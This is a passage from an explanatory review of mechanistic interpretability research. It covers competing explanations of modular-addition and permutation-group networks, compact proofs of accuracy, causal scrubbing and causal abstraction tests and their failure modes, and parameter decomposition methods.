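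Take 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock with *k* = 1, so that each hour is 30°. The inputs are at 300° and 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1, so the formulas give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5. That is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 2 each score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Adding the scores from a second frequency, *k* = 5, widens the gap:

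| Candidate | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimises), while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The researchers also fitted formulas to individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

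### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this procedure the *clock*. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second procedure, the *pizza*. One network with ordinary attention used the clock, while another with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight, used the pizza. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles.

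Instead of adding angles, the pizza network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and doubling its angle gives the angle of the answer. ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately, because they can compute absolute values and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The score for each candidate is then

*|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))*

To add 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, the pizza procedure finds their midpoint, which is at 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°, or 1 o'clock. But the midpoint is 0.26 from the centre, so the correct answer scores only 0.26. The sum 6 + 7 also equals 1, but its midpoint is near the edge, so the correct answer scores 0.97. In the clock procedure, the correct answer would score 1 in both cases. The pizza procedure fails completely on opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre,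 which has no direction.

A pizza network therefore needs circles with other frequencies, which place the same numbers differently, to cover these cases. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the pizza network's circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, the pizza network got 91.4% right and the clock network got 100%.

Some of the evidence for the clock would look much the same in a pizza network, because both have circles and repeating patterns. When the researchers kept one circle in the pizza network, the clock formula still explained about 75% of the variance in the network's output scores, while the pizza formula explained 99%. Someone who had never thought of the pizza might have accepted the clock formula as a rough fit.

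Two other tests distinguished the networks more clearly. One compared how an output score responds to small changes in the representation of *a* with how it responds to small changes in the representation of *b*. The two responses had an average similarity of 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. The other test gives a value near 0 if the correct answer's score depends mostly on the distance between *a* and *b*, and near 1 if distance hardly matters. The value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

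Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention between these two extremes. As attention became less constant, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and some may have used a mixture. By a strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer transformers used circles. Even a complete explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another trained on the same task.

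### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, but only 10 also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13.

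Frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar way, though less exactly. For 10 + 3, the first frequency favours 12, 1 and 2, the second favours 6, 1 and 8, and only 1 is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues proved that the correct answer can be separated from the rest using a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained used about that many.

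They also found a formula that fitted most first-layer neurons in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks. The formula gives a neuron's value before the ReLU as one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*. In most of the settings they tried, replacing the neurons with this formula did not reduce accuracy. Later layers of the transformers needed more complicated formulas.

This doesn't contradict Nanda and colleagues' finding that the neurons contain products of waves, because they fitted the neurons after the ReLU, which can create products from a sum of waves. But it does raise doubts about whether attention does the network's multiplication, as Zhong and colleagues had proposed.

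McCracken and colleagues found a plan that both kinds of network follow, but the networks can still differ in the steps they use to carry it out. They compare this to a search program that can store its list in more than one way, and accept that very different clock and pizza circuits could carry out the plan. If so, Zhong and colleagues were right that there are two procedures, and the two groups disagree partly about how much detail an algorithm includes.

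Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. They took the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, and in each one examined all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. If attention had already added the angles, the neurons' values before the ReLU should trace a circle, with one point for each sum. In both networks, the values filled a disc instead, as the pizza procedure predicts, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

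This is good evidence that the so-called clock network hasn't finished adding the angles when its MLP block begins. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the computation is the same, because two networks can process the same disc differently. Zhong and colleagues found that the distance between *a* and *b* strongly affected the correct answer's score in one network but had much less effect in the other. An explanation of both networks also has to account for that difference. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, produced a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions instead of a disc.

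### Two explanations of shuffling

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this system the group *S*₅ and the combining operation multiplication. A network with one hidden layer can perfectly learn the group's complete multiplication table, which has 14,400 entries.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account of modular addition to such networks. A *representation* assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The paper proposed that the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and compares the result with the matrix for each candidate *c*. The score for *c* is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for *abc*⁻¹, where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*. For modular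 addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

In the researchers' main network, two representations accounted for almost all the variance in the input weights and 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. When they removed the part of the hidden activity that carried the product in the larger representation, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that carried only *a* or only *b* had no effect.

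Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons received only a few distinct values from each input, depending on which *coset* the rearrangement belonged to. A typical coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

In one of their examples, a neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement belongs to this coset. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 2, which adds 2 to the neuron's input. If the second rearrangement moves the object in place 2 to place 5, it adds −2, and the total is 0. If it instead moves the object in place 4 to place 5, it adds 2, so the total is 4 and the neuron activates, which rules out the coset. A total of −4 would also rule it out, but the ReLU turns negative numbers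 into zero, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 questions of the form "does the object in place *i* move to place *j*?", and their answers identify the rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on *S*₅. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged. Their theory also predicted the effects of changes they made to the networks. For example, reversing the signs of one input's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the signs for both inputs left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, so that a single neuron could detect both positive and negative totals, greatly reduced the loss. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices that record whether a rearrangement is odd or even. They proved that counting shared cosets could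 produce output scores that correlate with the scores in Chughtai and colleagues' theory.

### What both explanations left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly. In every network they examined, the neurons both matched representations and followed cosets. But neither group had specified how the neurons combined to produce the answer.

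Chughtai and colleagues had claimed that the ReLU neurons multiply matrices, but hadn't fully worked out how. The coset explanation was too loose. In the example above, one input adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. A neuron with 0.04, 0.02, 0, −0.02 and −0.04 would follow the same rule, but its output might be too small to be useful. The coset explanation also left the output weights mostly unexplained and didn't cover the constants that the network adds to its output scores.

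Wu and colleagues found that the matrices of a representation can permute a small set of vectors. In the simplest case for *S*₅, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron uses one of these vectors for the first input and one for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons, one for each pair. All the neurons must also use the same additional vector when they read the inputs. If a pair is missing or the additional vector varies between neurons, each neuron can still fit both earlier descriptions, but Wu and colleagues' explanation no longer applies to the whole network.

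Their account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one of *S*₅'s two representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation couldn't fit, and the results went in the same direction. The original interventions' success therefore did little to confirm the coset explanation, although their failure could have refuted it.

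This also matters for modular addition, because McCracken and colleagues cite the coset explanation as evidence for their conjecture that networks use one algorithm for groups in general. They tested only modular addition themselves. Networks for different groups might have neurons that behave similarly but combine them in different ways.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the dispute to argue for continuous public review of interpretability research. They note that both earlier papers had passed peer review, and say that differences in method made their explanations impossible to compare. But both papers studied the same task with the same kind of network. They lacked a common test of whether an explanation was complete enough to account for the network's answers.

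### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) provides such a test by using an explanation to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. Running the network on every input would prove the exact share, but that takes a lot of computation. If the explanation is right, it should justify shortcuts, for instance by showing that two groups of inputs must give the same result. A fuller explanation should therefore make the proof shorter or raise the guaranteed accuracy. The proof has to assume the worst values the unexplained parts could take, whereas ablation and a related test called causal scrubbing usually replace those parts with typical values.

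Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP block. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The researchers used this explanation in increasing detail:

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
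|---|---|---|
| Nothing (checks all 16.8 million inputs) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the fact that attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining two terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is much shorter because it doesn't check every sequence. If the transformer is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The third proof saves more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers together, but it is less accurate because it uses the worst case for all of them.

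The guarantees also depended on how well the explanation fitted each transformer. Some proofs treated attention as a single pattern based only on the size of the numbers. When that description was more accurate for a transformer, the guarantee was usually higher for the same amount of work.

### Proofs from the rival explanations

Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 new networks trained on *S*₅. Their own explanation implies that a perfect version of the circuit treats every pair of inputs alike, so they could check that version on just one pair. They then calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the perfect ones. If the correct answer's lead was bigger than this difference, the real network had to be right.

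| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not given |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found many networks with missing pairs or a varying additional vector. Without the 45 networks that had these faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks matched both earlier descriptions of their neurons, so describing the neurons correctly was not enough to establish how the whole network worked.

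A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but the coset explanation's 0% doesn't prove it false, because a low guarantee may only mean that nobody has found a good proof. The networks were right every time, and Wu and colleagues admit that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned the explanation into a proof. They report no separate figure for Chughtai and colleagues' theory, but say that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

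### Why noise makes the proofs hard to scale

Unexplained noise is the main obstacle to using such proofs on larger models. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But if we don't know that they are independent, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the model will almost always be right, but the proof can't guarantee that it is right.

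Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer transformer. Three of the matrices that determine attention were each close to a simple pattern. When the researchers replaced each matrix with its pattern and assumed the worst about the difference, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out in full, but then they lost the saving in computation. Errors have more chances to compound in models with more layers, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't compound.

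Later work has extended the approach, still mostly on small problems. Wu and colleagues cite research by Yip and colleagues (2024) that used an explanation of the ReLU neurons to bound the errors of modular-arithmetic networks, in time proportional to the network's size. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also lists a study by Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and recommends compact proofs for any explanation of a network's causal mechanism because they measure both the explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. For larger models, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of how errors typically combine. This would stop small, unrelated errors from ruining the result but would no longer guarantee the model's accuracy.

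## How can an explanation of a whole mechanism be tested?

Researchers can test an explanation of a whole mechanism by changing values inside the network and checking whether the results match the explanation's predictions. These tests use a sample of inputs, so they work on larger models than compact proofs, which cover every input, but they can miss errors. The two best-developed tests are *causal scrubbing* and *causal abstraction*, and wrong explanations can pass both.

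### Causal scrubbing

If an explanation is right, many values inside the network should be interchangeable. Suppose that, according to the explanation, a neuron records only whether the input is greater than 3. Then swapping the neuron's value from a run on 5 for its value from a run on 8 shouldn't matter. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that makes all such swaps at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

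The researcher first draws the network's computation as a graph and the explanation as a smaller graph, then matches each step of the explanation to a part of the network. If the explanation is correct, the parts without a match don't matter.

In one example, a network receives three numbers and has internal parts A, B, C and D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks the second, and D records whether at least one check succeeded. C and the third number supposedly play no role. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works backwards from the output:

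1. D should represent "yes", so pick a random input that also gives "yes", such as (8, 0, 4), and use it to compute D.
2. On (8, 0, 4), A should represent "yes" and B "no". For A, pick a random input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, pick one whose second number is not, such as (6, 2, 5).
3. Give C a completely random input. Also replace the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore with numbers from random inputs.
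4. Compute D from the resulting values of A, B and C, and then compute the output.

The output now comes from a mixture of inputs, but if the hypothesis is right, it should still suit (5, 6, 7). The researcher repeats this many times and calculates

*performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)*

The shuffled loss is the loss the network would have if its answers were randomly paired with the labels. A score of 100% means the swaps did not raise the average loss.

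*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tried the method on a program that adds four digits from left to right. On [4, 9, 6, 1], the first step gives 4 + 9 = 13. Under the wrong hypothesis that this step adds the last two digits, the test can replace its value with the one from [2, 3, 5, 2], because 6 + 1 and 5 + 2 are both 7. That replaces 13 with 2 + 3 = 5, which alone changes the final answer from 20 to 12. The paper compared hypotheses for all 24 orders of addition and found that the error was larger when a hypothesis got more steps wrong.

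### What scrubbing found in small transformers

Researchers at Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. They thought that two heads checked whether the string started with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checked that no bracket closed before it opened. The explanation scored 88% with added details of how the first two heads got their information, 84% with added details of the third head instead, and 72% with both. A more specific explanation allows more swaps, so the most detailed version combined up to 51 inputs in a single run.

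They also tested the two-head copying circuit, which continues A B C A B with C, in a two-layer transformer. The simple account recovered only 35% of performance on web text where copying often helps. The score rose to 86% after they let the copying head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and included more of the information that the first layer passes to it. The simple account had therefore left out several important routes for information. But the test measured how well the model predicted the actual next word, so the explanation also had to cover when the model relies on copying.

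It isn't clear how good a score of 86% is. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later admitted to being confused about how to interpret the numbers. In a review of the work, Shlegeris said that the mostly negative results had helped persuade the team to abandon interpretability, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Results on toy models have sometimes been better. One commenter scrubbed the published explanation of modular addition and found that it held up quite well, although researchers have since disputed some details of that explanation.

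### How a wrong explanation can pass

Averaging can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the correct answer to each of four inputs is "yes", and a network gets only the fourth wrong. Someone proposes that the network always computes the correct answer. If that were true, the four inputs would be interchangeable, so the test replaces the network's answer to each input with its answer to a randomly chosen one of the four.

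| Input | Chance of a right answer before swaps | Chance after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 100% | 75% |
| Fourth | 0% | 75% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |

The false hypothesis gets a perfect score because the improvement on the fourth input cancels out the damage on the other inputs. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives two other examples of cancellation and says it is to be expected mainly when a network performs poorly.

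Comparing the loss on each input before averaging would expose this error. The method's developers prefer the average because some of a network's errors may be random noise, and they don't want to reject an explanation for failing to reproduce it. That is reasonable if the goal is only to learn why the network usually succeeds, but learning when it fails requires the comparison on each input or a separate test of whether the explanation reproduces the network's mistakes.

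A vague hypothesis can also pass. For positive numbers, 1/*x* < 1/*y* exactly when *x* > *y*. If a program computes two reciprocals and compares them, the hypothesis that it computes "*x* > *y*" in one step gets a perfect score, although the program never compares *x* and *y* directly. The method can reject a wrong account of the steps if the hypothesis lists them separately, but listing them does not improve the score. *A comparison of causal scrubbing* describes the extreme case, a hypothesis that every part of the network carries the entire input. This hypothesis allows no swaps, so it always passes.

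The test also depends on the data. If two features always occur together in the dataset, swapping inputs can't show which one a neuron detects. An explanation's score can also rise when it leaves out a part that lowers the right answer's score, such as one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. That rise can hide the fact that the explanation is missing a useful part too. Redwood Research suggests letting a critic add details to a hypothesis to see whether its score changes. A large change would show that the original hypothesis had left out something important.

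### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the network's answer. Causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change the answer, and checks whether the network gives the new answer the explanation predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

Suppose a network computes *a* × *b* + *c*, and a researcher believes that certain neurons store the product *P* = *a* × *b*. On the input (2, 3, 1), *P* is 6 and the answer is 7. On (4, 5, 9), *P* is 20. The researcher runs the proposed algorithm on the first input but replaces *P* with 20, which gives 20 + 1 = 21. Then the researcher runs the network on the first input, replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from its run on (4, 5, 9). If the network also outputs 21, it agrees with the algorithm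 on this test.

This operation is an *interchange intervention*. Repeating it on *N* pairs of inputs gives the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

*IIA = (1/N) · Σ [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]*

The bracket is 1 when the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. In the example, ignoring *c* or adding the wrong product would lower the score even if the network gave the right answer on every ordinary input.

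In early work, researchers had to guess where the network stored each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a wrong guess could make them miss a real structure. A later method, *distributed alignment search*, trains a rotation of the network's activity to find directions that behave like the proposed variables. This helps when a variable is spread over many neurons, but the test then includes a search for a place where the explanation works.

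Even an IIA of 100% doesn't prove that an explanation is right, because the test compares only final outputs. If a network always outputs zero, an explanation can include any number of imaginary steps as long as the last one multiplies by zero. *A comparison of causal scrubbing* also describes *locally consistent abstraction*, which checks each step of an explanation against its immediate inputs. This can catch a wrong intermediate step, but if the network averages the outputs of two identical circuits, the method will often accept an explanation that includes only one of them.

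### When the map does the work

The map between the network and the algorithm can also do some of the computation. Suppose the network's first layer only copies *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher could define *P* in that layer as the product of the copied *a* and *b*. To change *P* to 20 on the input (2, 3, 1), the researcher then keeps *a* = 2 and changes *b* to 10, as this map specifies. The later layers compute 2 × 10 + 1 = 21, as predicted.

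This works for any swap as long as *a* isn't zero, so the IIA is 100% even though the first layer never multiplied anything. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) warn that a sufficiently complex map can make a bad explanation pass the test, and they relate this to what Sutter and colleagues (2025) call the non-linear representation dilemma.

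Distributed alignment search would reject this explanation because a rotation can't produce the product *a* × *b* from separate copies of *a* and *b*. But a rotation can produce a sum, so if the network computed *a* + *b* + *c* instead, a direction in the first layer could stand for *a* + *b* before the network had added anything. Restricting the map to rotations therefore rules out some false explanations, but it assumes that networks store variables along straight directions. A test with this restriction may miss a variable stored along a curve.

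### The dispute over dormant pathways

Even with a simple map, patching can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023) called such cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the method with the same toy network that Makelov and colleagues used. It copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden neurons:

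*H₁ = x*, *H₂ = 0*, *H₃ = x*

*output = 0·H₁ + 2·H₂ + 1·H₃*

Only *H*₃ carries the answer. *H*₁ varies but has no effect, and *H*₂ could have an effect but is always zero.

A researcher now runs the network on 1, which gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and patches in information from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between *H*₁ and *H*₂. The difference in *H*₁ is 4, and the patch spreads it equally over both neurons, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch produced this output by taking information from a disconnected neuron, *H*₁, and sending it through an inactive one, *H*₂. The usual test still counts the patch as a success, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction carries *x*.

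Makelov and colleagues propose removing the part of the direction that the next layer ignores and checking whether the patch still works. If most of the effect disappears, they call the result an illusion. Wu and colleagues reply that the correct direction, *H*₃ alone, also fails this check. The shortened patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original change from 1 to 5.

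The same calculation gives 2.6 for the dormant direction, or 40% of the change, so the check would favour the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code rescaled the shortened direction to length 1, and they expect this to make the correct direction look even worse. But in this network, rescaling gives an output of 5 for both directions, so both pass and the check still fails to pick out *H*₃. It may do better in a real MLP block, where the next layer reads many directions instead of one.

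Wu and colleagues agree that such effects will be common but consider them facts about the geometry of a network's activity, not illusions. The word matters less than what someone concludes from the patch, which shows that changing this direction can control the output but not that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs. Here, a simple ablation tests whether it does, because setting *H*₁ and *H*₂ to zero changes nothing and setting *H*₃ to zero removes the answer.

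The evidence from real models is also disputed. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in GPT-2 that represented whether the recipient's name came first or second in an IOI sentence. In the MLP blocks, the directions they found had an IIA between 0% and 4.2%, although the model did the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They therefore relied on the change in the gap between the two names' scores instead. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find the variable, and report values of around 85% for another language model. The two measures don't contradict each other, because a patch can shift the scores without changing the answer. But the low IIA makes this a weak example of a convincing explanation that turned out to be false.

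### Trying the tests on known mechanisms

Researchers can check which tests work by trying them on systems whose mechanisms they already know. Tracr, for example, compiles a written program into a transformer's weights. InterpBench provides partly artificial models with specified circuits, and the MIB benchmark offers standard tests of how well methods locate circuits and variables.

Méloux and colleagues paired ten systems, not just neural networks, with their accepted explanations. For example, they paired simulated gas particles with the gas laws, predators and prey with equations for their populations, a Tracr transformer with its program, and a 6502 processor with its logic gates. They then made invalid versions by altering the system, the explanation or the map between them, and tried more than thirty measures on both the valid and invalid versions.

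Six further experiments used subtler faults, in which the invalid version either gave the same results as the valid one under ordinary observation or failed only under particular interventions. Measures based on matching outputs, or on the information a system contains, did not reliably detect these faults. IIA detected only two of the six.

The researchers' own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six. It is the average of

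*D(explanation's values after a change, system's translated values after the matching change)*

where *D* measures how far apart the values are. It can change several variables at once and compare intermediate values as well as outputs. It also adds noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out, which should have no effect if those parts really don't matter. Without this last step, it missed two of the six faults.

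The measure usually needed about 30 interventions to detect a bad explanation, but rare errors take more to find. If an explanation is wrong on one input in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The number of tests depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network.

These results are good evidence that comparing outputs alone isn't enough. They are weaker evidence that the new measure would work on a language model, because none of the ten systems is a trained neural network and the researchers built the maps by hand. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure only evaluates a map that someone supplies, so a contrived map could still pass.

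### Can a score prefer the worse circuit?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the scores that researchers use to choose between circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared circuits of the same size on fourteen tasks, four in ordinary language models and ten from InterpBench. They scored how closely each circuit's probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then used another 100 prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. For the later-year task, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid year.

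They counted a pair of circuits as *misranked* if the one with the better score did worse on the second set of prompts. They began by editing known circuits, replacing between one part and 75% of the parts. When they filled in the missing parts with values from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks. When they used zeros instead, the share of misranked pairs on the later-year task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in those pairs the circuit with the better score did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

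They then compared circuits that four automatic methods had found. One of these, Edge-SP, learns which connections to keep. The results for the four language-model tasks were:

| Search method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
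| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The average loss is how much worse the higher-ranked circuit did in misranked pairs. The losses are small when the replacement values come from other prompts. One or two points correspond to about one or two of the 100 test prompts, so many of these pairs may be near-ties. Across all three kinds of replacement, this score and two other common ones all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. The loss reached five points in only 144 of those, so serious mistakes shared by all three scores were uncommon, at about 0.9% of all comparisons.

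Geng and colleagues attribute persistent misrankings to *context distortion*. When researchers replace everything outside a circuit, the parts inside it receive unusual inputs, and a worse circuit may perform better on them. To test this, the team took 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts, but the search could try up to 50 sets for each pair of circuits. The result shows that context can determine which circuit looks better. It would be stronger evidence that context distortion caused the misrankings if the same search rarely reversed correct rankings.

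The study measured only behaviour, so even the circuit it counts as better could reach the model's answers by different steps. Its main lesson is that a better search won't help if the scoring method rules out the better circuits that the search finds.

### What each test can rule out

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on six levels:

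1. *Representation:* the model's activity contains some information about the feature.
2. *Accessibility:* a specified kind of decoder can read the feature accurately.
3. *Identification:* researchers have found the feature's actual direction.
4. *Functional substitution:* replacing the activity with its reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour.
5. *Causal deployment:* changing the feature affects behaviour through the proposed pathway.
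6. *Mechanistic faithfulness:* the explanation predicts the effects of new changes, both inside the model and on its behaviour.

A higher level doesn't always include the lower ones. A decoder can read a feature accurately without revealing its direction. The transcoder that turned the XOR network into a lookup table reached level 4 but not level 6. Patching the dormant direction in the toy network changed the output, but not through the pathway the network normally uses, so the patch alone doesn't establish level 5.

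The same scale applies to tests of whole mechanisms. Each level below is the highest that a good result can support. Except for proofs, that support covers only the inputs and changes tested.

| Test | Level | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a feature from the activity | 2 | The information is absent or hard to read | The model never uses it |
| Running a circuit or substitute alone | 4 | The kept parts can't produce the behaviour | Different steps, or a score that depends on the replacement values |
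| Checking whether a circuit repeats the model's errors | 4 | The circuit explains only correct answers | The same errors arise by different steps |
| Testing a circuit under other conditions | 4 | The circuit works only on the prompts used to find it | Different steps with the same results |
| Patching along a direction | 5, with a check that the pathway is normally active | The direction can't affect the answer | A dormant pathway, without that check |
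| Causal scrubbing | Part of 6 | Missing information that lowers average performance | Errors that cancel, vague steps, features that always occur together |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Part of 6 | An algorithm that predicts the wrong answers after swaps | Imaginary steps, omitted parts, a map that does the computation |
| Causal abstraction error | 6 | Wrong intermediate values and omitted parts that matter | Contrived maps, errors too rare for the sample |
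| Compact proof | Outside the scale | Accuracy below the guaranteed level | A better explanation, or a wrong one behind a low guarantee |

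## Can a model be explained from its weights instead of from examples?

Researchers can explain a model partly from its weights, but they still need examples to find out which weights matter. The weights stay the same for every input, so an explanation of them isn't tied to anyone's choice of prompts. A circuit found on one set of prompts, however, may not apply to another, and tests such as causal scrubbing cover only the inputs they are run on.

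### Writing the weights as a sum

A list of all the weights would describe a model perfectly, but nobody could understand it. *Parameter decomposition* tries to write the weights as a sum of simpler components, each with its own function. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They expect a single component to hold this fact, even if it is spread over many neurons and layers. Removing that component should change only the outputs that depend on the fact.

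There are endless ways to split a set of numbers into a sum, so their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, trains the components with three losses:

1. *Faithfulness* is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
2. *Minimality* is the error when only a few components are active. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes, keeps the top *k*, and compares the resulting output with the original network's.
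3. *Simplicity* is the sum of |λ|^*p* over the active components, with *p* between 0 and 1. The λs are a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its separate directions. This loss favours matrices with few such directions, or low *rank*.

The method has practical problems. Each component is as large as the whole network, and someone has to choose *k* without knowing how many components an input needs.

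Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with rank-one matrices, which read one direction and write one direction. They also replaced the gradient estimates with small networks that predict each component's *causal importance*, *g*, on each input. During training, the method multiplies each component by

*m = g + (1 − g)·r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, *m* is always 1 and the component stays intact. If *g* is 0, *m* can be anything from 0 to 1, so the output should survive the removal of any part of the component. The full loss is

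*faithfulness + β₁ · (output error) + β₂ · (output error, one layer at a time) + β₃ · Σ gᵖ*

The last term pushes the method to call as many components as possible unimportant, and the βs set how much each term counts.

### Networks with known components

Both methods were first tested on small networks whose components the researchers thought they could work out in advance. One network compresses five numbers into two dimensions and then restores them, so each input should have its own component. The stochastic method found all five, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the true ones and 99.3% of their length on average. The attribution-based method's components were about 10% too short. When the researchers added a layer that passes the two dimensions on unchanged, the attribution-based method failed, while the stochastic method correctly found two more components.

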